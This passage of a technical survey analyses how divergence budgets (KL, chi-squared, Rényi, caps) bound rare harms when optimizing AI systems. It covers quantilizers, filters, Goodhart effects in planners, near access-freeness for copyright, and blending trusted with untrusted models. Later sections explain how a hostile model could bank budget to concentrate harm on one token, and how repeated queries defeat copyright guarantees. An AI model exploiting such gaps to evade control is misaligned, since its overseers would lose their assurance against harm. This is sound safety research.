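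Hahami and colleagues need no detector, because their method penalizes outputs on which several reward models disagree. If the uncertainty about an output's reward is normal with standard deviation s, their cautious reward is the mean minus s²/(2β). With β = 0.5 and s = 1, the deduction is 1, which is enough to cancel an advantage of 1 in mean reward. The penalty does not correct errors that all the models share, such as overrating the same harmful output.

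The third option is to correct the reward using expert labels, and the result depends on which outputs the experts label. In the trivia experiment, 256 labels on answers drawn from the base left the error rate of the new optimum above 33%, because 97% of those answers were already correct. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead draw from a distribution they call the envelope. For each output, they take the highest probability that any plausible correction of the judge could give it after optimization, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. About half of these draws were wrong answers, and 256 labels cut the error rate to 2.1%.

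The same approach worked in a more realistic test, where a small model learned to write clinical notes from transcripts of consultations. The judge scored completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Of the base model's notes, 1.6% contained three or more invented vital signs. After the researchers revised the judge using eight labelled notes from the base model and trained against it, 19.8% did. When they used eight notes from the envelope instead, only 1.0% did, and completeness scores still rose. Another language model labelled the notes and judged the results in place of a physician, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

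These methods need harmful outputs to label. When a harm has a probability of one in a million, the envelope helps only if at least one of the plausible corrections would make the harmful outputs likely.

### When training stops short of the optimum

Training only approximates the tilt. The formula for J(Q) also measures what a near miss costs, because the shortfall of any distribution is

J(T) − J(Q) = β · KL(Q‖T).

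*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes this as a standard fact. If training gets within ε of the best possible objective, then

KL(Q‖T) ≤ ε/β.

The trained system is therefore within a KL budget of ε/β of the tilt, so the bounds for an arbitrary Q apply with the tilt as the new base. If R = 1, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, a shortfall of 1% of the reward range, the budget is 0.02 nats. When the optimum's harm rate is at its limit of 7.4 in a million, the trained system's can be as high as about 0.4% by the exact calculation, more than 500 times that limit.

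Some distribution reaches that rate, so the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. To guarantee that the harm rate at most doubles, from 7.4 to 14.8 in a million, ε would have to be about 0.0000014. Nobody could confirm an ε that small in practice, because even estimating the best possible objective, β · ln Z, to that accuracy could take more than 100 billion samples from the base.

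Averaging over prompts makes the shortfall harder to interpret. The tilt is optimal for each prompt separately, so if rewards are bounded, its harm factor is at most exp(R/β) on every prompt. But a shortfall of 0.01 is usually an average, so a system that matches the tilt on nearly every prompt but always does harm on one in 600 can stay within it.

*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the matching identity for agents that act over many steps rather than producing a single output. The shortfall is β times the KL divergence between the agent's distribution over whole trajectories and the optimal agent's. Here, a trajectory has a fixed probability of ending at each step, set by the objective's discount factor.

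Real training may miss the tilt even after long runs, because a biased gradient can lead it to settle somewhere else. Of the ways of adding the KL penalty that Shah and colleagues studied, only one gives an unbiased gradient, and two of the biased ones led to instability or collapse when used to train language models. These errors are not chosen to cause harm, so a harm rate of 0.4% is probably far too pessimistic for an ordinary training run. But the proof that the rate stays below 7.4 in a million no longer applies, so a developer would need other evidence for that bound.

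Errors in the reward have a similar effect. Suppose we would trust the optimum for an intended reward, but training uses a proxy. A lemma in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* implies that, if the errors are small compared with β, the divergence of the proxy's optimum from the intended one is roughly the variance of the error divided by 2β². An error with a standard deviation of 0.1 at β = 0.5 gives 0.02 nats, the same as the training shortfall above. The variance is over the optimized system's outputs. A proxy can be accurate to within 0.01 on the base's outputs and still fail on the outputs that optimization makes more likely.

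### Goodhart in the planner

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tests a robot planner that computes the tilt exactly. At each step, the planner simulates 256 action sequences, weights each in proportion to exp(score/λ), and executes the first action of the weighted average. These weights are the KL-regularized optimum with β = λ if the base is the uniform distribution over the 256 sequences. The sequences are noisy variations on a policy cloned from demonstrations or earlier data. The scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons of short clips, made by people or a simulated teacher.

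Their main lemma is another change-of-measure inequality. It uses the chi-squared divergence, χ²(Q‖P), which is the average over the base of (Q/P − 1)². Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals. The true improvement from selecting plans then differs from the improvement in score by at most

σ · √χ²(Q‖P).

The difference is the average, under the base distribution P, of (Q/P − 1) times the error's deviation from its mean, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this average gives the bound. The difference equals this bound if the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight it receives, so no smaller bound holds in general.

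This guarantee is weak for the tilt at very low temperatures, where the planner puts all its weight on the top-scoring plan and √χ² is √255, or about 16. With normally distributed scores, the best of 256 plans scores about 3 standard deviations above the average, so an error spread of only 0.2 standard deviations could account for the whole apparent gain. The guarantee gets weaker as plans are added, because √χ² grows like the square root of their number and the top score grows far more slowly.

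Bakshi and Bose prove that the best guarantee comes from a different set of weights, proportional to how far each score exceeds a cutoff and zero below it. These weights are the optimum under a penalty on χ² in place of KL. The right temperature satisfies

λ · √χ² = σ,

and the planner can compute the left-hand side from its own weights. If that side is below σ, the search is already too hard. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no choice of weights guarantees any improvement, because the differences in score could be entirely error.

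In the experiments, harder search often made the robot perform worse. On a task where a simulated arm opens a drawer, a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons predicted held-out comparisons with 97% accuracy. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none with hard search. The cloned policy succeeded every time without search. As search got harder, a simulated running robot's average return fell from 480 to 262 with a scorer trained on crowd-sourced labels, but rose from 884 to 980 with a perfect scorer. On a third task, opening a window, search with a learned scorer helped at every strength.

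Accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't predict which of these would happen. A drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's own proposals. For the human labels, much of the trouble came from 55 pairs that the labeller couldn't tell apart. With all 300 pairs ranked by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. This is consistent with the theory, in which the true return of the selected plans rises as λ falls exactly when score and true return are positively correlated under the planner's current weights.

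Within each task, true return followed roughly a single curve when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence. The χ² weights fell near the same curve as the exponential ones, so they helped mainly by staying closer to the proposals. In this planner, then, the results depended mostly on the amount of movement rather than the type of divergence, a question the Rényi experiments in the previous section left open.

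The temperature rule needs a value for σ. Disagreement among five scorers underestimated the true spread by a factor of up to 2.8, since scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes. The cautious reward of Hahami and colleagues would have the same weakness. Bakshi and Bose instead ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true return and estimated σ from how often the scorer agreed. With this calibration, the robot succeeded in every run on the drawer task and a plate-sliding task, and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. On the window task, the caution reduced the gain.

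A deployed robot would need a person to provide those rankings. When the person who had labelled the training data also ranked the calibration pairs, the rule gave the scorer too much weight, and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. When a second person ranked them, the drawer opened in all 10, but the planner hardly searched.

The experiments cover small scorers in simulation, with 10 to 20 runs for most settings. The harm in them is a failed task, which is common and easy to see. The lemma bounds average performance at a single planning step, so it doesn't limit how often a rare catastrophe occurs. A developer who relies on the tilt to prevent rare catastrophes still has to show that the reward doesn't favour them on the outputs that optimization makes likely, and samples from the base contain almost none of those outputs.

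## Which extra assumptions make the bounds tighter?

In the running example, a KL budget of 1 nat allows the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to rise to as much as 9.5%. An extra assumption about how the selected distribution differs from the base can lower that limit to 0.13%, or to a few in a million. The assumptions in this section all limit how often the system produces outputs with a very high density ratio. A developer can guarantee some of these assumptions by choosing the right selection procedure, but others need evidence about the system.

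### Splitting harm by density ratio

Pick any threshold t, and divide the harmful outputs into those with a log ratio of at most t and those with a higher one. Selection has made each output in the lower group at most exp(t) times as likely, so together they have a probability of at most exp(t) · P(H). The higher group can't be more likely than the set of all outputs, harmful or safe, with a log ratio above t. This gives

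Q(H) ≤ exp(t) · P(H) + Q( log ratio > t ).

A KL budget limits the last term only weakly. The log ratio averages at most k over Q's outputs, but negative values can offset some of the large positive ones. To see by how much, write u for the density ratio. The outputs with u below 1 lower the average by the base's average of u · ln(1/u), and u · ln(1/u) is never more than 1/e. The positive log ratios therefore contribute at most k + 1/e to the average. By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity with average a exceeds t at most a fraction a/t of the time),

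Q( log ratio > t ) ≤ (k + 1/e)/t.

In the running example, the best threshold is about 9.6 nats, which makes the first term 1.5% and the second 14.2%, for a total of 15.7%. This is looser than the exact 9.5%. Most of the total comes from the second term, which shrinks only like 1/t as the threshold t rises. The first term grows exponentially in t, so no threshold makes both small.

### Capping the density ratio

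If no output has a density ratio above c, the second term disappears at t = ln c, and q is at most c · p. Best-of-n selection always meets this condition with c = n. With n = 6, the divergence is about 0.96 nats by the formula that Mroueh proved, and the harm rate is at most 6 in a million. This bound holds for any scorer, even one that always prefers harmful outputs, and doesn't require computing any density ratios.

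Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed another capped rule, the quantilizer. It ranks the base's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction f in proportion to their probability under the base. Each of those outputs becomes 1/f times as likely, so q is at most p/f and the divergence is ln(1/f). A budget of 1 nat corresponds to the top 36.8%, and the harm rate is then at most 2.7 in a million. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the same bound for expected cost: at most 10 times the base's when choosing from the top 10% of actions, and at most 100 times when choosing from the top 1%.

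Taylor also showed that if all we know about a hidden cost is its average under the base, no rule with the same worst-case guarantee has a higher average score than the quantilizer. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the output with the highest density ratio, so the guarantee depends only on that ratio. For a given limit on the ratio, a rule gets the highest average score by raising the ratios of the top-scoring outputs to the limit and dropping the other outputs, which is what a quantilizer does.

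The bound on expected harm requires that harm is never negative. Suppose 1% of the base's actions do 1,000 units of harm, another 1% do 1,000 units of good, and the rest do neither. The average harm is zero, so the bound for a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would be 100 times zero, which is zero, even though the quantilizer could choose only the harmful actions. The bound on the probability of a harmful event doesn't have this problem, because a probability can't be negative.

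MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution. They also behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Sampling from the top 1% takes roughly 100 draws per output but moves the system only 4.6 nats from its base. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this makes the method "likely uncompetitive" with using a bigger model and training it for longer.

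### Filtering a model that already exists

A developer can also add a cap after training. Vyas and colleagues describe a filter that draws an output from the optimized model, computes its log ratio against the trusted one, and accepts it if the log ratio is at most t. Otherwise it draws again. If the filter accepts a fraction ν of draws, no accepted output has a density ratio above exp(t)/ν, so

q ≤ exp(t) · p/ν.

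A KL budget sets a minimum on how often the filter accepts an output. By the Markov bound above, a system within 1 nat of its base has a log ratio above 2 nats on at most 68% of its outputs. A filter with t = 2 therefore accepts at least 32% of them, and the harm rate after filtering is at most 23 in a million.

Vyas and colleagues also give a smoother version, which accepts an output y with probability min(1, exp(t) · P(y)/Q(y)). At t = 0, its acceptance rate is exactly one minus the total variation distance between the two models. If the divergence is at most 1 nat, that distance is at most about 0.66, so the filter accepts at least a third of draws. The harm rate is then at most about 3 in a million. The filter can therefore give any system within 1 nat of its base nearly the same protection as a cap of e on every density ratio, but it requires an average of up to about three draws per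 output.

The filter also reduces the benefit of optimization, because it rejects unusually good outputs along with unusually bad ones. If training raised a normally distributed score by 1.41 standard deviations, the filter with t = 0 cuts the gain to 0.71. The developer must also be able to compute the probability of a complete output under both models.

Vyas and colleagues tested the stricter filter on an image generator. They added many copies of two images to a standard dataset and treated those images as copyrighted. They trained one model on all the data and two comparison models on separate halves, each containing only one of the two images. For each generated image, they calculated the larger of its log ratios against the two comparison models. These values formed two clearly separated groups, and the group with the larger values consisted exactly of copies of the two images. A threshold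 of 500 bits removed 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model was a copy.

The resulting cap on the density ratio was about 2^501, which would be useless for a one-in-a-million harm. But a model is far less likely than one in a million to reproduce an image it has never seen. Vyas and colleagues estimate that probability at about 2^−7680 for a typical image in this dataset, so the filtered model's chance of an exact copy would still be below 2^−7000. That estimate doesn't cover near-copies, which are more likely to occur by accident.

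### When the log ratio stays near its average

A system can have an acceptable bound without a strict cap if its log ratio is rarely far above the average. Vyas and colleagues call the log ratio (ε, δ)-concentrated if it is within a fraction ε of its average on all but a fraction δ of Q's outputs. They prove that, with the budget in nats,

Q(H) ≤ exp( (1 + ε)k ) · P(H) + δ.

The proof uses the decomposition above with t = (1 + ε)k. The average log ratio is at most k, so only the exceptional outputs can have a log ratio above t, and their total probability is at most δ.

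With k = 1 and ε = 0.5, the first term is 4.5 in a million, so the bound is useful for a one-in-a-million harm only if δ is also a few in a million. The image generator did not meet this condition before filtering. 3.5% of its outputs were in the higher hump, so δ was at least about 3.5%, and all of those exceptions were copies. The harm occurred only in the exceptions, so examining typical outputs would not have revealed it.

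### Limiting the average density ratio

A budget on chi-squared divergence makes high density ratios Q/P much rarer than a KL budget does. It limits the ratio's average over Q's outputs, which equals 1 + χ²(Q‖P), while a KL budget limits the average of the ratio's logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, KL(Q‖P) is at most ln(1 + χ²(Q‖P)), so a chi-squared budget of e − 1, or about 1.72, keeps the KL divergence within 1 nat.

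Applying Markov's inequality to the ratio gives

Q( log ratio > t ) ≤ (1 + χ²) · exp(−t),

which falls exponentially in t. The decomposition then limits the harm rate in the running example to 0.33%. A direct calculation does better. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument that Bakshi and Bose used for robot planners also applies to a yes-or-no harm, whose standard deviation under the base is √(p(1 − p)). It gives

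q ≤ p + √( χ² · p(1 − p) ),

or 0.13%. Reweighting the harmful and safe groups as in the worst case for KL reaches this limit, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

The chi-squared limit also falls much faster as the base gets safer. It shrinks like √p, the rate Russo proves for a rare action, while the limit under a KL budget shrinks like 1/ln(1/p). Lowering p from one in a million to one in a trillion reduces the chi-squared limit a thousandfold, to 1.3 in a million.

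Rényi divergences, which the section on expected harm introduced, cover the range between KL and a strict cap. The order-2 divergence is ln(1 + χ²). For any order α above 1, a budget of d nats gives

q ≤ ( exp(d) · p )^((α−1)/α).

Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive an equivalent bound from a formula that generalizes the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. (Their definition of the divergence has an extra factor of 1/α, which is omitted here.) There is also a short direct proof. The average of (Q/P)^α under the base is exp((α − 1) · D_α). By Jensen's inequality, the harmful outputs alone contribute at least p · (q/p)^α to this average, and solving for q gives the bound.

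The table shows the bound for a budget of 1 nat and a base harm rate of one in a million. The last column shows how much optimization each assumption still allows, measured by how far an optimizer within the budget can shift a normally distributed score without changing its spread.

| Order α | Bound on q | Largest shift (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 31% | 1.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.4% | 1.15 |
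| 2 | 0.16% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.019% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 9.8 in a million | 0.45 |
| Infinite (capped ratio) | 2.7 in a million | 0 |

At order 1.1, the formula gives a looser bound than the exact KL limit of 9.5%, which still applies. At infinite order, no shift is possible, because the density ratio between a normal distribution and a shifted copy is unbounded. An optimizer can still improve the score in other ways, such as quantilizing.

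Russo studies success conditioning, a common training method with a chi-squared interpretation. A developer samples outputs from the base, keeps the ones that succeed, and trains the system to imitate them. If the base succeeds with probability s, an exact imitation makes no output more than 1/s times as likely, so the harm rate is at most p/s. A quantilizer is the special case in which success means scoring in the top fraction f.

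Russo proves that when a single choice of action is conditioned on success, the relative improvement in the success rate equals the chi-squared divergence between the new and old choice probabilities. The method therefore changes the system's choices only slightly when the improvement is small. In Russo's example, a system picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After conditioning on success, it picks the better one 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to only 50.005%.

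The identity concerns success as defined by the chosen criterion. Russo also analyses proxies, such as counting an output as a success only if its reward exceeds a threshold. In a simulated choice among 100 options, moderately high thresholds improved the true objective more than faithful conditioning did, but very high thresholds made it worse because they favoured options with volatile rewards over reliably good ones.

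### When selection only shifts a normal distribution

Knowing the form of the selected distribution can also replace a cap. Suppose scores are normally distributed under the base, and training shifts that distribution upwards without changing its shape. The KL-regularized optimum does this to a normally distributed reward, and a budget of k nats shifts it by √(2k) standard deviations.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the event of a given base probability that becomes most likely under Q is the one made up of the outputs with the highest density ratios. Here those are the outputs with the highest scores. The top one in a million start 4.75 standard deviations above the base's average. After the shift that threshold is only 3.34 above the new average, and the system exceeds it 0.042% of the time. In general,

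q ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + √(2k) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

This worst case is harsher than the previous section's examples with normal rewards because all the highest-scoring outputs are harmful. The limit is still more than 200 times lower than under a KL budget alone, and it falls quickly as the base gets safer, to 2.3 in a million when p is one in a billion.

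The decomposition is fairly accurate in this case. The log ratio is normally distributed under Q, with mean k and variance 2k, and the best threshold gives a bound of 0.060%. The Rényi bound is 0.062% at the best order, which is about 3.7.

The next table compares this shift with the capped rules when scores are normally distributed. The last column gives the harm rate if all the highest-scoring outputs are harmful.

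| Selection rule | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average score (standard deviations) | Highest harm rate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1.41 standard deviations | 1.00 | 1.41 | 420 |
| Best of 6 | 0.96 | 1.27 | 6 |
| Random choice from the top 36.8% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.7 |
| Random choice from the top sixth | 1.79 | 1.50 | 6 |

Choosing from the top sixth gives a higher average score than the shift does, and its highest possible harm rate is 70 times lower. But its KL divergence is nearly twice as large, so a developer who compared the two rules by KL divergence alone would choose the shift, which is more dangerous. The shift has the smallest KL divergence of any rule that reaches the same average score, but it raises the score partly by making the most extreme outputs hundreds of times more likely.

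The argument's weak point is its assumption about the distribution's shape, which has to hold nearly five standard deviations from the average. A sample of a few thousand outputs contains no data that far out.

### What samples can confirm

A developer can estimate how often the log ratio exceeds a threshold by sampling from the optimized model and computing each output's probability under both models. Suppose 10,000 independent samples all have log ratios below 4 nats. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of the system's outputs exceed that threshold. The decomposition adds exp(4) · p, or 0.0055%, so the harm rate is at most about 0.035%. This test needs a trustworthy value of p but no detector for harmful outputs. Lowering the 0.03% bound to one in a million would take about 3 million samples, all below the threshold. The result applies only to the prompts and conditions in the test.

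Samples are much less informative about the chi-squared divergence over whole outputs. In an earlier example, Q raised the probability of extreme harms from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. That change alone adds about 100 to the divergence, but a sample of 10,000 outputs would usually contain none of these harms. The divergence at a single step can be calculated exactly, because a language model provides the probability of every possible next token. Russo suggests using this single-step divergence to monitor training, because it requires no new outputs or reward labels.

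No finite sample can confirm a strict cap, because an unseen output may exceed it. The developer has to enforce the cap through the procedure that produces the outputs, as best-of-n, quantilizers and the filter do. The guarantee doesn't carry over to a new model trained to imitate their outputs, because the usual imitation loss measures KL(S‖Q), the unsafe order described earlier. Here S is the distribution of the selected outputs and Q is the new model's distribution. If the loss is within 0.01 nats of its minimum, the new model's harm rate can still be about 1%, however rare harm is under S.

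### Near access-freeness and its critics

Vyas and colleagues developed their bounds for copyright. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work in its training data, its output distribution diverges by at most k bits from that of a "safe" model that was not trained on that work. They measure divergence with either KL divergence or the logarithm of the largest density ratio. With the largest ratio, their bound on events, Q(H) ≤ 2^k · P(H), means the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to copy the work.

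One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each possible output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. If each original model outputs its own memorized work half the time and the two otherwise behave identically, the combined model never outputs either work, and its density ratio against each original is at most 2. In a test with language models of 350 million parameters, the combined model predicted text slightly better than the two originals.

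In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen (2026) proves that this construction can still copy training data word for word. In his counterexample, the training algorithm stores every work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a user enters that description, the model trained on the work outputs it with probability 1. The other model gives the work only a tiny probability, but the first model gives every other output a probability of zero, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the work every time.

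Aloni Cohen explains why this is consistent with the bound on events. The value of k that the construction guarantees depends on the prompt. The two models barely overlap on this prompt, which makes k so large that the bound allows copying with probability 1. A developer who measured k only on ordinary prompts would miss the problem.

A second theorem covers models with the same small k on every prompt. The safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip. The other model has memorized the training data, and when a user asks for a particular bit of it, the model biases the coin slightly towards the right answer. With k = 0.1 bits, the right answer comes up 53.6% of the time. About 1,000 repetitions are enough to recover a bit with 99% accuracy, and a user who does this for every bit can reconstruct the whole dataset. The event bound holds for each answer, but it doesn't cover the text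 the user assembles from many answers.

In experiments, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked image generators protected by a version of the filter by querying them repeatedly and keeping the image closest to a target work. According to Aloni Cohen, repetition raised the rate of infringement from 0.40% to 13.64% with the work's original caption as the prompt, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with specially optimized prompts. He considers this strong evidence of weaknesses in the filter, but notes that the experiments fixed the acceptance rate instead of the threshold. The theorem about the filter therefore doesn't apply directly, because a fixed acceptance rate lets the cap rise on the prompts where the log ratios are high.

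These results undermine the claim that near access-freeness by itself prevents copying. The event bound still holds for a single output, as long as k is small on the actual prompt and the safe model is unlikely to cause the harm on that prompt. The same conditions apply to harms other than copying. If a user can assemble dangerous instructions from many harmless-looking answers, the event H and the cap both have to cover the whole interaction.

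Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann raise a separate, legal objection. They argue that showing you would have copied a work from somewhere else is no defence to infringement. Aloni Cohen agrees and concludes that any protection comes from making similar outputs unlikely, regardless of what the safe model would have done.

His alternative puts the cap on the training process. Under differential privacy with parameter ε, adding or removing one item of training data changes the probability of any set of trained models by a factor of at most exp(ε), plus a small allowance δ. Whatever a user does with the model is further processing of it, so the same limit applies to the user's final text after any number of queries. Suppose that each copyrighted work influences at most one training item. A user who would copy with probability at most β, when using a model trained without the work, then copies with probability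 at most

( exp(ε) · N + 1 ) · β + N · δ,

where N is the number of copyrighted works that influenced the training data. With ε = 5 and N = 200,000, the multiplier on β is about 30 million. Aloni Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical for that reason, and expects the approach to be most practical for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of carefully checked items.

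## How does a budget add up over tokens, steps and repeated use?

The divergence over a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, where a step is one token for a language model or one action for an agent. A limit that looks negligible per token can therefore still permit a lot of harm. At 0.001 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a total budget of 1 nat, the same as in the running example, and all of it can go into a single token.

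### The chain rule

Suppose an agent acts, observes how its environment responds, and acts again. Write x_t for everything that has happened before step t, including the prompt, and a_t for the action at that step. The probability of a whole trajectory τ under Q is a product of two sets of factors, the probabilities Q(a_t | x_t) of the agent's actions and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Under P the actions have probabilities P(a_t | x_t). If the environment responds in the same way to the same history, its factors cancel in the density ratio, which leaves

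ln( Q(τ)/P(τ) ) = Σ ln( Q(a_t | x_t) / P(a_t | x_t) ), summed over the steps t.

Now average over the trajectories that Q produces. For a fixed history x_t, the average of one term over the next action is the KL divergence between the two systems' choices at that point. So

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ Σ KL( Q(· | x_t) ‖ P(· | x_t) ) ].

This is the chain rule for KL divergence. When a language model writes a single answer, the actions are tokens and the environment does nothing.

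By the data-processing inequality, the total KL budget also limits the probability of every later consequence of the trajectory, however indirect.

The cancellation fails if the environment treats the two systems differently, for example if attackers change their prompts when they learn that a company has switched models.

The chain rule takes an expectation under Q, so it weights the divergence at each step by the probability that Q reaches that step. If a system enters an unusual state once in a thousand runs, and its behaviour there diverges from the base by 100 nats, those steps add only 0.1 nats to the total.

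### One decisive token

Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and harm depends on a single choice at a known point, such as whether an agent confirms a deletion. The base makes the harmful choice one time in a million. If a developer limits the average divergence to 0.001 nats per token, the total budget is 1 nat. The system can match its base on 999 tokens and use the full budget on the token that makes the choice. The harm rate can then reach 9.5%, as in the running example.

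A strict cap of 0.001 nats on every token is much better in this case. It holds the harmful choice to about 0.023%.

But the strict cap loses nearly all of its advantage if harm can begin at any token. Suppose each of the 1,000 tokens has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting harm under the base, so the chance per answer is again one in a million. With a cap of 0.001 nats per token, each token's chance can rise to about 0.0096%, and the chance over the whole answer can rise to 9.1%.

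Long outputs use up the guarantee entirely. At 0.001 nats per token, the total passes 13.8 nats after about 13,800 tokens, and the bound for a one-in-a-million harm becomes vacuous. A fixed budget for the whole run avoids this growth. (Cohen and colleagues nevertheless found that longer episodes drift further from the base, which the section on imitation takes up.)

### Blending a trusted model with an untrusted one

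The blending proposal in the LessWrong post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* applies a KL limit at every token:

1. Run the trusted and untrusted models on the text so far, and get each one's probabilities for the next token.
2. Start from the trusted model's probabilities and move towards the untrusted model's, as far as the KL limit allows.
3. Draw a token from the blend, add it to the text, and repeat.

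The post doesn't specify an exact blending rule, since the chain rule gives the same total for any such rule. The trusted model must sample with some randomness, because no finite budget allows a token it would never choose.

In one of the post's examples, a doctor asks which of two drugs to give a patient. The answer contains one bit of information, but a model naturally spreads it over a dozen tokens, so limiting the bits in the output channel would severely impair the system long before it limited the model's influence. KL divergence counts only what the untrusted model adds to the trusted one. If the trusted model would choose each drug half the time, always choosing the right one requires a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

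Always choosing the wrong one also takes 0.69 nats. A KL budget gives little protection when the trusted model is merely uncertain, because p is then large. Many high-stakes decisions are like this.

The trusted model also has to be reasonably good at the task. In the post's toy experiment, the trusted model was a small network trained to predict number sequences, and the untrusted model was a version of it trained for a different reward. The highest possible reward under a KL budget levelled off well below the untrusted model's, because the trusted model assigned high probability to tokens unrelated to the reward. With an untrained network in its place, the reward could approach its maximum, although the trained network did better at small budgets.

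The post also considers letting the amount of budget used vary from token to token. Once the budget ran out, the blend would continue as the trusted model. But the untrusted model can plan around the unlikely tokens the blend has already produced, and the post leaves open how this affects the total.

### Anchored Decoding

He and colleagues settle that question for their copyright method, Anchored Decoding. At each token, the method looks for the distribution closest to the risky model, R, whose divergence from the safe model, P, is within the current allowance. The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

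Q(y) = P(y)^(1−w) · R(y)^w / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put a price λ on divergence from P and minimize KL(Q‖R) + λ · KL(Q‖P). Collecting the logarithms turns this into (1 + λ) times the divergence of Q from the geometric mean with w = 1/(1 + λ), plus a constant, so the minimum is the geometric mean itself. A numerical search finds the largest w that the allowance permits. If R is already within the allowance, the method samples from R.

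The same formula is an exponential tilt of P with reward ln(R(y)/P(y)). On a memorized passage, that reward is highest for the token that continues the copy, so the reassuring results for tilts whose reward is unrelated to harm don't apply.

The user sets a rate of b nats per token, which gives a total budget of k = bT for a text of up to T tokens. The allowance at token t is

t · b − (divergence used so far) − (prefix debt), or zero if this is negative.

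Tokens on which the models agree use almost none of the budget, and the unused part stays available for later tokens. The prefix debt reduces the budget for suspicious prompts. For each prompt token, the method computes the log of the ratio of its probability under R to its probability under P, then averages the five largest values. The opening of a famous novel produces a large debt, so the method begins by sampling from the safe model alone.

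He and colleagues prove that if every step stays within its allowance, whatever the text so far, and the allowances add up to at most k, then the divergence of the whole sequence is at most k. This bound follows from the chain rule and is the KL version of near access-freeness. Carrying unused allowance forward preserves the guarantee, because a positive allowance brings the running total to at most t · b minus the debt, and a zero allowance leaves the total unchanged. Since this is true for every possible text, the limit holds however later steps depend on earlier tokens.

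Banking unused budget lets a hostile model do more within the same limit. At b = 0.001, an untrusted model that imitates the safe one for 999 tokens accumulates almost the whole one-nat budget, and can then raise the probability of a final token from one in a million to about 9.5%. Without banking, the limit would be 0.023%. A model that has only memorized books doesn't time its departures from the safe model this way, but a model trying to cause harm might. The prefix debt doesn't guard against this because it depends only on the prompt.

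### What the guarantee implies about copying

He and colleagues tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. The safe model had 1.8 billion parameters, and the risky one was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They generated up to 200 tokens at rates from 0.1 to 20 nats per token, so the total budgets ran from 20 to 4,000 nats.

The third column below gives the limit that a KL budget alone would place on the probability that the first 64 tokens copy a protected passage exactly. It assumes a divergence of at most 64b over those tokens and a surprisal of 204.8 nats, Vijayavallabh's median for a 64-token protected passage. That median comes from a different model and different books, so the limits are only illustrative. The next column shows how often the output scored above 0.4 on a standard measure of word sequences shared with the real text, which He and colleagues count as heavy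 overlap. A language model graded fluency from 1 to 5, and accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported.

| Nats per token (b) | Total budget (nats) | KL limit on exact copying | Measured heavy overlap | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0 | about 10⁻⁸⁹ | 0.0% | 3.0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 16% | 0.0% | 3.5 | 24% |
| 1.5 | 300 | 47% | 0.0% | 3.9 | 48% |
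| 3 | 600 | 94% | 0.9% | 4.0 | 53% |
| 5 | 1,000 | vacuous | 4.3% | 4.0 | 53% |
| 15 | 3,000 | vacuous | 20.5% | 4.0 | 54% |
| Risky model alone | no limit | none | 23.0% | 4.0 | 52% |

At 5 nats per token, the method removed about 80% of the difference in copying between the two models, averaged over six measures, and kept the risky model's fluency and accuracy. But at that rate the KL limit guarantees nothing about a typical passage, so the only evidence that the method works there is the experiment.

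At lower rates, the algorithm guarantees more than a total KL budget alone would. A system with only a total budget could choose at random, at the first token, whether to copy the entire passage, and use all of its divergence on the runs where it does. Anchored Decoding caps the divergence along every possible text, so it can't concentrate the budget on a few runs.

The difference depends on how many unlikely tokens the copy requires. Suppose a passage has surprisal S, divided equally among m tokens, while the rest are predictable. At each of the m tokens, the simple bound from the binary divergence limits the probability of continuing the copy. Multiplying these limits, and noting that the product is largest when the budget is spread evenly, gives

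q ≤ ( (k + m · ln 2) / S )^m.

At 1.5 nats per token, the budget for the first 64 tokens is 96 nats. The upper limit on the probability of copying a text is 47% if one token carries all the surprisal, but it falls to 2.7% if the surprisal is spread over five tokens and to 4 in a million if it is spread over twenty. Real prose has unlikely words in every sentence, which is consistent with how rarely copying occurs at this rate. These limits apply to one exact text, and the limit for a large set of near-copies would be higher. They also don't help when the harm depends on a single token.

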